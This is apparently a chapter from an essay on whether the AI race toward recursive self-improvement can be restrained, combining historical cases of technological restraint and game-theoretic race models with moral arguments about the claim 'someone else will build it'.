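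In December 2024 an international group of scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror life themselves, warned in *Science* that nobody should create it. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reported in February that these scientists believed no one was still trying to make mirror bacteria, and that several American funders had refused to pay for such work. A UNESCO bioethics committee had recommended a worldwide moratorium, but the major scientific bodies hadn't adopted one. In July the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. It doesn't cover privately funded work, which would take a new law to stop. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) reported that nobody had created mirror life as of November.

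This is encouraging, but it's easy to refrain from doing something you can't yet do. Scientists already disagree about mirror ribosomes, which would build mirror proteins. Some want to use them to make drugs outside cells. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that others consider them a red line, because they could be an important step towards a whole mirror organism. AI companies have the same difficulty, because each piece of research they automate is useful in itself and no single piece obviously completes the self-improvement loop.

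Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) warn in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that someone might still build it because they reject the warnings, think they can control it or want a weapon. They say governments must act before anyone succeeds, because containment might be impossible from then on. They also want the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so. That promise makes sense for mirror bacteria, because having them would not protect a country from someone else's.

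### Did anyone give up much?

One objection is that these were easy sacrifices. Biologists lost a few months. Parents who fear passing on a disease can usually have their embryos screened instead of edited. Nixon still had nuclear weapons, and many of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons had an ally that kept them. Drug makers can produce many useful mirror molecules chemically, without a mirror cell. These cases are consistent with the view of Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of Mechanize, that people hold back only when a technology has good substitutes or its advantages come slowly.

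AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, has looked for harder cases, in which people had strong incentives to develop or use a technology but chose not to, or were cautious about it (Korzekwa, 2023, *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*). One case is geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring the world benefits of roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting only for itself would gain at least tens of billions. No large country does it, because nobody knows that the risks are small, and opposition from scientists and environmental groups has held back the research that might show whether they are.

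Medicine has similar cases. In a *challenge trial*, doctors infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. In a table of resisted technologies, AI Impacts estimates that avoiding such trials during the covid pandemic cost $1–10 trillion and led to between 100,000 and a million deaths. Grace adds that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, though the bacterium kills 500,000 people a year.

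These figures are rough and hold only if the technologies would have worked. But if they are even close to correct, people sometimes give up enormous benefits out of caution, and doing so is not always wise.

In the medical cases, the people who said no would have received very little of the benefit. An ethics board that approves a challenge trial gets the blame if a volunteer dies, but hardly any credit if the vaccine arrives a month sooner. An AI company is in nearly the opposite position, because it keeps much of the profit from a faster system while everyone else bears most of the risk. So the medical cases are better evidence that a regulator would restrain AI than that a company would restrain itself.

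Profit also depends on how dangerous people think the technology is, as Borretti's argument about superintelligence implies. Grace compares an AI that would probably destroy the world to a machine that spreads caviar on roads, which we could build but have no economic reason to build. A company might still build such an AI by mistake, or because its leaders underestimate the danger.

### Counting what nobody built

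Another objection is that five cases are few compared with all the dangerous things people have built. Maas replies that we undercount restraint. Most people know about the hydrogen bomb, but few have heard of Edward Teller's plan, never carried out, for a weapon 670,000 times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. People also tend to explain restraint away afterwards by saying that the technology would never have worked, and that its developers would have raced to build it if they had thought it might.

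Suppose people seriously considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 50 and held back from 50. Historians record 45 of the ones people built but only ten of the others. Anyone relying on the record would conclude that people held back in ten of 55 cases, or 18 percent of the time, when the real figure is 50 percent.

But a list of unbuilt technologies also includes some that people abandoned because they were useless or too expensive. If that was true of half the unbuilt ones in the example, people held back out of caution only 25 times. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases but says that many need much more investigation. Maas also looked specifically for restraint, so the list can't be used to estimate how often it happens. In some of these cases restraint may still fail, as it might with germline editing.

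The forgotten cases of restraint were probably also the easiest, since an idea that one committee quietly dropped leaves fewer records than one that several governments badly wanted. Even if restraint is much more common than it looks, most of it may have happened when little was at stake, so we can learn little from it about AI. The better-documented cases are more useful because we can see what determined whether people held back.

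### What made restraint work, and does AI have it?

Four conditions recur in these cases:

| Case | Few could do it | Easy to detect | Little to lose by waiting | Shared view of the danger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | No, but most relied on one funder | Fairly | Yes | Enough to justify a pause | Everyone paused, then resumed under rules |
| Germline editing | No | Not before a birth | Yes, for most families | Yes | One known offender by 2023 |
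| Biological weapons | No | No | Yes for the US, but Soviet leaders disagreed | Partly | The US stopped and the Soviet Union cheated |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, a few dozen states | Fairly | Only with an ally's protection | Mostly, about their spread | Nine states have them |
| Mirror life | Nobody can yet | Unclear | Yes | Yes, among most experts | Nobody has built it |

No single condition is essential. Many people could have edited embryos, for example, but very few did. The weapons treaties suggest that detection matters a great deal. The Soviet Union signed both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and it cheated on a massive scale on the second, which had no inspectors. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty also let the Soviet Union keep its nuclear weapons, while the Biological Weapons Convention required it to give up its biological ones. With so few cases,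 we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

Self-improving AI clearly meets the first condition for now. Only a handful of companies can work at the frontier, and they depend on a few chip suppliers, although open-weight models are not far behind. A funder or supplier that most of the field relies on could have the kind of influence the NIH had in 1976.

Detection is harder, because outsiders can see a large data centre, which may use as much electricity as a city, but not what its chips are doing. The same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a successor in the afternoon, much as a Biopreparat plant could make vaccines or anthrax. It is even harder to tell from outside whether people still approve each step of the research. So a ban on full RSI would resemble the biological weapons treaty unless inspectors could enter the companies, question the staff and read the records.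 METR did some of this at Anthropic, but only with the company's permission.

The companies also have a lot to lose by waiting. Maas notes that people have found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to build, had an uncertain payoff and earned nothing along the way. AI, by contrast, earns money at every stage. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* makes a similar comparison with nuclear power, whose benefits take much longer to arrive. A company can train and release an AI system within a year, and may break even within a few years.

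But the loss depends on what people are asked to give up. They would lose far more by giving up all advanced AI than by giving up anything in the table, except perhaps nuclear weapons. They would lose much less by giving up only the closed loop, if supervised research can produce most of the same medicines and software more slowly. A ban on the loop therefore has a better chance than a ban on AI, provided that inspectors can tell the loop apart from other AI research.

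Many experts think self-improving AI could kill everyone, while others think the chance is tiny. This disagreement needn't rule out a pause. In 1974, some biologists were sure that recombinant DNA was harmless, and they stopped their experiments anyway. Biologists only had to agree that nobody yet knew whether it was safe and that a few months' delay was worth it. A longer delay would be harder to agree on, especially one without an end date.

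Berg also held off on his own experiments before he asked others to stop theirs. Leaders of AI companies who warn of catastrophe have so far offered brief delays and continued to build. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down further if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, a condition Berg didn't set.

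## Does competition force everyone to race?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would favour a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) use this exchange to ask why companies race if each would rather they all slowed down. The usual answer is that competition leaves them no choice. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can help show when that is true.

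### Payoff tables and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Conitzer considers two companies that must each decide whether to start full recursive self-improvement (RSI). A *payoff table* lists what each company gets from every combination of choices, and this one has a single unknown number, *r*. A company gets a benefit of 1 if it starts RSI, and no benefit from its rival's RSI. Each RSI process that either company starts also does expected damage *r* to both companies, where *r* is the probability of a disaster multiplied by how bad it would be. If a disaster would be 30 times as bad as the benefit is good, a 5 percent chance of one makes *r* equal to 1.5.

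Conitzer begins by assuming that the damage adds up, so that two processes cost each company 2*r*. If *r* is 3/4, the payoffs are as follows, with yours first and your rival's second:

| | Rival builds | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| You refrain | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

If your rival builds, you get −1/2 by building and −3/4 by refraining. If your rival refrains, you get 1/4 by building and 0 by refraining. Building is your *dominant strategy* because it is better either way. The same is true for your rival, so you both build and get −1/2, although you would both get 0 if you both refrained. This is a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, but would both do better if both kept quiet.

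Game theorists call a combination of choices an *equilibrium* if nobody can gain by changing only their own choice, even if the outcome is terrible for everyone. In this table, the only equilibrium is for both companies to build.

Many people describe the AI race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, but *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by someone who teaches philosophy, rejects that description, as did some people at the FAR.AI event Conitzer attended. In Conitzer's game, the answer depends on *r*, the harm each process does to each company. A company that builds a process gains 1 and loses *r*, so if *r* is below 1, building is its best choice whatever its rival does. If both build, each gains 1 and loses 2*r*, so both end up worse off than if neither had built when *r* is above 1/2. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. Below 1/2, both companies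 build and both gain. Above 1, each company does better not to build, whatever its rival does, because building would harm it more than help it.

Conitzer says most people at the event would have put *r* well above 3/2. If company leaders agreed, and if the damage does add up, competition would give nobody a reason to build.

### The flammable house

The damage might not add up. Perhaps RSI always ends in catastrophe or never does, and nobody knows which. Two attempts would then be no more dangerous than one. With *r* at 3/2, the table becomes:

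| | Rival builds | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| You refrain | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

If your rival refrains, you do better to refrain, because 0 is better than −1/2. If your rival builds, you do better to build too, because you face the damage either way and building at least gets you the benefit. Neither choice is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one where both build and one where both refrain. Game theorists call this a *Stag Hunt*. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather hunt the stag if the other does too.

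Conitzer prefers a different story. You and a neighbour rent the two halves of a house that may be built from extremely flammable materials. You both like candles. If the materials are flammable, a candle in either half will burn down the whole house, though everyone will get out. You would never light a candle if you lived there alone. But if your neighbour is going to light candles anyway, leaving yours unlit won't save the house, so you might as well enjoy them.

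It seems crazy for two sensible people to end up like this. Conitzer's best explanation is habit. You both used to light tiny candles, which never gave off enough heat to start a fire, and now only large ones are available. Similarly, AI companies are used to everyone pushing ahead with weaker systems, so each expects the others to push ahead with RSI too. He thinks people should be able to coordinate on the safer choice.

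Companies have a better chance of avoiding a race in a Stag Hunt than in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each company gains by breaking an agreement not to race, so the agreement needs penalties. In a Stag Hunt, neither company wants to break an agreement that the other is keeping, so each only needs to be confident that the other will keep it.

Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between his two assumptions. The same reasoning covers a case he doesn't work out, in which a second process adds half as much risk as the first:

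| What happens | Risks add up | Second process adds half as much | Second process adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build and both gain | *r* below 1/2 | *r* below 2/3 | *r* below 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1/2 to 1 | 2/3 to 1 | Never |
| Stag Hunt | Never | 1 to 2 | *r* above 1 |
| Refraining is always best | *r* above 1 | *r* above 2 | Never |

### How sure must you be that your rival will build?

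In a Stag Hunt, your best choice depends on what you expect the other side to do. Conitzer doesn't calculate how confident you must be that the other side will cooperate before cooperating is your better choice, but you can calculate it from the numbers in his table.

Take the version with *r* at 3/2 and no added risk, and let *q* be the chance that your rival builds. Building gives you −1/2 whatever your rival does. Refraining gives you −3/2 if your rival builds and 0 otherwise, or −(3/2)*q* on average. Building is therefore better if

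(3/2)*q* > 1/2, which means *q* > 1/3.

A company that expects RSI to do it more harm than good still has a selfish reason to build it if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do so. That probability must exceed 1 − 1/*r*, which is about 33 percent when *r* is 1.5, 67 percent when *r* is 3 and 90 percent when *r* is 10. The more dangerous a company thinks RSI is, the more confident it must be that its rival will build it before it has a selfish reason to do the same.

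Fear of being left behind lowers the threshold for the rival's chance of building above which a company does better to build too. Conitzer assumes that a company gains nothing when its rival builds, though he notes that the figure could be positive or negative. Suppose that a company that refrains while its rival builds also loses 1, because it loses its customers or its country loses a war. Refraining then gives −(5/2)*q* on average, and the threshold falls to 1/5. In the game in which risks add up, with *r* at 3/2, refraining was best whatever the rival did, but with this added loss, building is better if the rival's chance of building is above 1/2.

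So if a company fears that its rival will build, it can be rational for it to build too, even if both think the result would be harmful. Belief in inevitability also makes a race more likely. If each company is certain that the other will build, *q* is 1 for both, and by this threshold both should build.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe shared by everyone cancels out of each side's decision, so the fear of coming second dominates. In Conitzer's second table, this is right if your rival is certain to build, because you lose *r* whether you build or not. But if your rival might refrain, the catastrophe doesn't cancel out, because you might avoid it by refraining too.

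The value of *q* that matters is the chance that your rival builds *if you refrain*, and your own choice may affect it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rely on this point. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best people in every kind of thinking.) They start with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two countries. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. They then lower two of the payoffs:

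- The payoff from a race between both countries falls from 2 to 1, because haste raises the risk of war and of losing control of the AI.
- The payoff from racing alone falls from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser, who could steal the winner's models or sabotage its data centres.

Their conclusion that racing is no longer the dominant strategy is true only in a strict sense. In the revised table, racing does as well as refraining if the rival refrains, and better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival should still race. Their stronger argument is that no rival is certain to race, and a country that starts racing may convince its rival that it has to race as well. They also expect cooperation to bring benefits, which would make refraining better than racing when the rival refrains.

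Conitzer's game assumes that both companies suffer equally, that each moves only once, that neither can check what the other is doing, and that they agree about *r*. It also assumes that they can't choose to build more carefully. Other models relax some of these assumptions.

### When one side is ahead

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two countries, one of which is ahead. Each can race, at a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both countries an amount that can be far more than 1. Depending on that cost and the size of the lead, they find four possible situations, which they call worlds:

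- *Safe harmony*: catastrophe would be so costly that both countries pause.
- *Preemption*: both race, because each fears the other's victory more than it fears catastrophe. The Prisoner's Dilemma is one example.
- *Trust*: both would rather pause together, but neither wants to pause alone, as in the Stag Hunt.
- *Subversion*: the leader pauses, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

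Preemption is most likely when the two sides are nearly level. Subversion makes it harder for the leader to start a general slowdown by pausing first, because that pause gives the laggard its chance. In the model, a pause is easier to sustain when the prize for winning is smaller. It is also easier to sustain when there is some doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all, since neither side can then count on winning.

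Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more realistic because people increasingly see the danger. (Two of the seven authors are from the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a moratorium.) But public worry changes the incentive to race only if it changes how leaders compare catastrophe with losing to a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

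There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave when they fall behind in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Unsafe development always earned more in the current round, but each unsafe choice raised the player's chance of losing everything at the end. Players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. The data did not support the prediction that the level of risk would affect their choices.

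In that game, though, an unsafe player risked only their own winnings, so we can learn little from it about how people would treat a danger to everyone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studies the same race with AI models as the players and finds that they follow more extreme policies than people do.

### Racing to the precipice

A company that has decided to build can still choose how careful to be. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice as a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for a lack of skill by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

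Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for *enmity*. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care which team wins, and if *e* is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous by *ε*, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens 1/*n* of the time. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

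*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the gain from cutting safety stays the same.

With *μ* at 2 and *e* at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
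|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the danger increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that discovers it is weak has a reason to cut safety to make up for it. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, they can also respond to a close race, so the danger depends on how far the leader is ahead of the runner-up. The leader has to cut safety until the runner-up would no longer gain by cutting further, which happens when the leader's safety level, *s*, equals the lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster.

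But extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. Weak teams then take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *μ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

The most alarming figures also depend on extreme enmity. If *e* is 0.1, so that a disaster is ten times as bad as losing, the three figures for five teams fall from 60, 67 and 67 percent to 0, 3 and 12 percent. People who think extinction would be far worse than a rival's victory should therefore be careful about citing the model as proof that a race must be reckless. In the model, a race is reckless if the racers hate losing almost as much as disaster, or don't believe the disaster will be that bad.

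In most recent models, more competitors mean more danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the same resources are split among more firms, the firms spend more on speed and less on safety. Past a critical market size, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much competition speeds up AI development. He considers the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. He assumes that three racing companies would get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 percent. The rule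 takes into account only what the companies themselves stand to lose, so they would slow down this much even if they didn't care about anyone else.

In Gan's model, the companies race because each wants to win the prize and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing only the prize would close more than 90 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, or 69 percent if the original risk is 25 percent. These shares are smaller if each company first has to bear the full danger, and Gan calls the calibration illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent are not measurements but come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

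Gan also finds that one company slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partway. But the company still removes some of the danger, whereas in the flammable house example it would remove none.

### Can rivals watch each other?

Companies can slow down, see what their rivals do, and speed up again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's.

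If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the risk of disaster is lower than this, racing is worth it and the firms won't stay at the safe pace. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because it loses its own growth and still suffers from its rival's. If the risk is higher than (1 − *g*)*α*, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival didn't. Between the two levels, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

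In one of their examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 1/2, so the two levels are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, a firm with a small lead gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down for a while against a rival that never does, compared with 0.3448 if it races. Slowing down lowers its payoff by only about 1.5 percent, but that is enough to keep a purely selfish firm racing.

The threat of a race can keep both firms at the safe pace. If one starts racing, the other will too, and both lose the benefits of restraint. But a firm can develop a model in secret for months before releasing it, and by the time its rival finds out, it may have a lasting lead. When the risk is in the middle range, the firms keep to the safe pace only if each would find out soon enough that the other had started racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as METR, could shorten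 this delay.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous, but in their model teams learn who is ahead and then choose their safety levels only once, so nobody can reward a rival for being careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm learns whether its rival has kept to the safe pace and can respond. A company may be tempted to cut corners if it knows a rival is close behind, but it can slow down more safely if it knows the rival has slowed down too. An inspector who reported only whether each company was keeping to an agreed limit could give companies that assurance without revealing much about how close their rivals were.

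*Racing to Ruin* adds distrust. Each firm suspects its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop, and learns only after a delay if its rival has stopped. If the firms have little trust in each other, both race until disaster strikes. If they trust each other more, racing forever and stopping immediately are both equilibria. If they have a lot of trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever.

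As with the earlier belief threshold, each firm needs some trust in its rival, but the amount can be surprisingly small. With one set of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative numbers, stopping immediately can be an equilibrium if each firm thinks there is at least about a 9 percent chance that its rival is sensible. The figure is low because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever, while a firm that stops alone loses comparatively little. The model assumes that a firm that stops is safe from its own technology and keeps its profits, which may not be true of an AI system that nobody can control.

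Faster news about rivals can make it harder for both firms to stop. A firm that will soon hear whether its rival has stopped has more reason to wait for that news, so each may wait for the other to go first. Speeding up the news therefore at first raises the amount of trust they need, and if trust is only just above that 9 percent, this can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop. Much faster news makes it worthwhile to stop first, because the rival will follow almost at once.

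### When one optimist is enough

Estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of more than a hundred, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that everyone agrees about how dangerous the project is. With such disagreement, the most optimistic company may decide for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how a group will go ahead too often if any member can go ahead alone, even if every member wants only what is best for all.

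Say ten companies could each start a project that is in fact too dangerous. Each studies the question honestly but has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding the project is safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done it. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they became the country's most hated pest.

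The 40 percent figure assumes that the companies make mistakes independently. But AI companies read the same research and hire each other's staff, so they will often be right or wrong together. If they always were, the figure would be only 5 percent.

Companies could reduce the problem by sharing their evidence or letting a group decide. A company could also allow for the curse by itself if, before going ahead, it asked why nobody else had and considered that it might be the one that made the biggest mistake. In one version of the model, four actors who do this should each go ahead only if their estimate of the project's value is at least as large as the typical error in their estimates. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is therefore not, as people often assume, a problem for everyone who can act alone. That is right in theory, but in practice executives would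 have to treat their own confidence as a warning sign.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends acting without everyone's consent. A group can also be too cautious, and Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If ten regulators could each block a good project, and each had a 5 percent chance of misjudging it, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them blocked it. But people can usually reconsider a veto, while they may not be able to undo RSI.

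The curse can also start a race among people who know that building is a mistake. Suppose the flammable house example, with *r* at 3/2, has ten companies instead of two. You are sure that building is a mistake, and you think each of the other nine has only a 5 percent chance of deciding otherwise. The chance that at least one of them builds is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 percent. That is above the threshold of one in three, so you have a selfish reason to build. If the others reason the same way, all ten will build. You would lose that reason if you could see that nobody else had started and knew you would find out in time if anyone did.

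## Does "someone else will build it" justify building it?

A company that expects a rival to build self-improving AI may have a selfish reason to build it too, even if it thinks the result will do more harm than good. Some leaders of AI companies also use this expectation as a moral defence. They argue that someone will build it whatever they do, so they do nothing wrong by building it themselves, and may do some good if they are more careful than their rivals. Other people go further and conclude that there is no point in asking whether anyone should build it.

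### Does anyone have a duty to stop it?

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. We don't blame people for failing to prevent an earthquake. If nobody could prevent recursive self-improvement (RSI), nobody would have a duty to prevent it, although it might still be a disaster that people ought to prepare for.

A few governments acting together could stop RSI for now, but a single company can't, and its leaders may think this excuses them. Suppose a car has rolled onto a child, and two strangers nearby could lift it together but not alone. Neither has a duty to lift it alone, but each has a duty to take hold of the bumper and call the other over.

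The philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that we can blame even a random group of strangers for doing nothing if it was obvious what they should have done. If it wasn't obvious, we can sometimes blame them for not organising themselves well enough to decide. AI companies can organise much more easily than strangers can, because there are only a few of them and their leaders know each other.

A company that can't stop its rivals from building RSI can still decide not to build it. The principle that "ought" implies "can" therefore excuses the company for failing to stop them, but not for building RSI itself.

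A company's obligations to the others may still depend on what they do. If the second stranger walks away, the first achieves nothing by pulling at the bumper. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which is like one stranger offering to lift if the other does. The offer is reasonable, but both strangers can make it and then wait for each other. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), says he has no confident answer about whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you would do it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who does so has an even greater responsibility to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

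### From "can" to "ought"

People also make the opposite inference, from what they can do to what they should do. The systems theorist Hasan Ozbekhan criticised this habit in a 1960s essay, *The Triumph of Technology: "Can" Implies "Ought"*. He thought that technological societies had come to choose their goals by what was feasible, so that once people were able to do something, they felt they had to.

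J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, described the same habit at his security hearing in 1954. In 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Nobody had a working design then, and he stopped resisting after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one in 1951. He told the hearing that "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it", and argue about what to do with it only afterwards.

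But Oppenheimer had also signed a statement in 1949 warning that the hydrogen bomb might become a weapon of genocide. A better design did not address that danger, and if anything made the warning more urgent. Similarly, discovering how to automate the last step of AI research would show a company that recursive self-improvement is possible without showing that it is a good idea.

Hardly anyone would defend, on its own, the claim that we ought to build something because we can. The claim is more tempting to people who fear their rivals. They reason that if we can build it, our rivals can too, and if they can, they will, so we had better build it first.

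### The replaceability argument

Set out in full, the argument that someone else would do it goes roughly like this:

1. If we don't build the system, someone else will.
2. The result will then be at least as bad as if we had built it.
3. So our building it makes the world no worse.
4. An act is wrong only if it makes the world worse than it would otherwise have been.
5. So it isn't wrong for us to build it.

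This is the *replaceability argument*. If the replacement would do a worse job, one can make the stronger claim that we ought to build the system. Steps 1 and 2 are predictions about other people, and step 4 is a moral principle that many philosophers reject.

Replaceability is sometimes a valid consideration. In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines a hundred miners trapped by a flood. Four people standing on a platform would weigh enough to raise the lift and save them. You could be one of the four, or you could save ten other people elsewhere by yourself while someone else takes your place on the platform. You should save the ten. Anyone who counted their share of the rescue as 25 miners and stayed would let ten people die without saving any more miners.

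So asking what would happen without you can't always be a mistake. But in Parfit's case you use the fact that someone will replace you as a reason to do good elsewhere, while in the replaceability argument a company uses it as a reason to do something harmful.

### George and the weapons laboratory

The best-known case of this second kind comes from Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health, has small children and can't find work. An older chemist offers to get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he can't accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with greater zeal.

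A *consequentialist*, who judges acts only by their results, will tell George to take the job because his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive more slowly.

Williams thinks that is the wrong answer, and that consequentialists reach it too easily. Their theory makes George as responsible for the weapons the other man would develop as for any he develops himself, which Williams calls *negative responsibility*. Williams argues that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make him the person he is. Williams thinks it is absurd to expect George to drop it whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best consequences, and he considers that demand an attack on George's integrity.

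One objection to George's refusal is that he protects his own integrity at other people's expense. Williams doesn't think integrity should always come first. In his other example, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but will release nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thinks Jim probably should. Jim would save nineteen lives, and he can be nearly certain of that because the soldiers are in front of him, ready to fire. George has only an older colleague's guess about what another chemist would do. Few people would admire George for refusing the job if billions of lives depended on his taking it, but he would first need much better evidence that they did.

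George's case also supports AI companies less than it seems to. The older chemist wants George to take the job because he would do the work slowly. A safety-minded company that joins the race to RSI offers the same benefit only if it works more slowly than whoever it replaces, and companies at the frontier work quickly.

### When one person's act makes no difference

Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, defends the consequentialist view and accepts that an act that makes no difference isn't wrong. But he thinks people are often mistaken when they say their acts don't make a difference.

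Glover imagines a hundred villagers, each with a lunch of a hundred baked beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive, and each bandit eats one villager's lunch. The bandits later feel guilty, so each starts taking a single bean from every villager's plate instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit says he has harmed nobody, but the villagers still go hungry. Each bandit has still taken a hundred beans, the equivalent of one lunch, and Glover concludes that we should count each bandit's act as a fraction of the total harm, not as zero.

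Suppose 5,000 people each do a small part of the work on an AI that has a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion of us. That is 80 million expected deaths, or 16,000 per person. This calculation assumes that the danger grows in proportion to the number of people working on the AI, and Parfit's example of the trapped miners shows that equal shares can mislead when someone else would take your place. But the opposite assumption, that each person adds nothing to the danger, can't be right for all 5,000.

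Some outcomes instead have a sharp threshold, as elections do. If a company would abandon RSI only once 50 of its researchers had resigned, the first 49 resignations would achieve nothing by themselves. A researcher who doesn't know how many others will resign might still have a 2 percent chance of deciding the outcome, which could be worth a great deal.

Glover adds that acts have side effects, some of which he calls spirals. For example, a political party that loses a few supporters looks weaker and so loses more. He also argues that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". When one chemist turns down weapons work, the next finds it easier to do the same.

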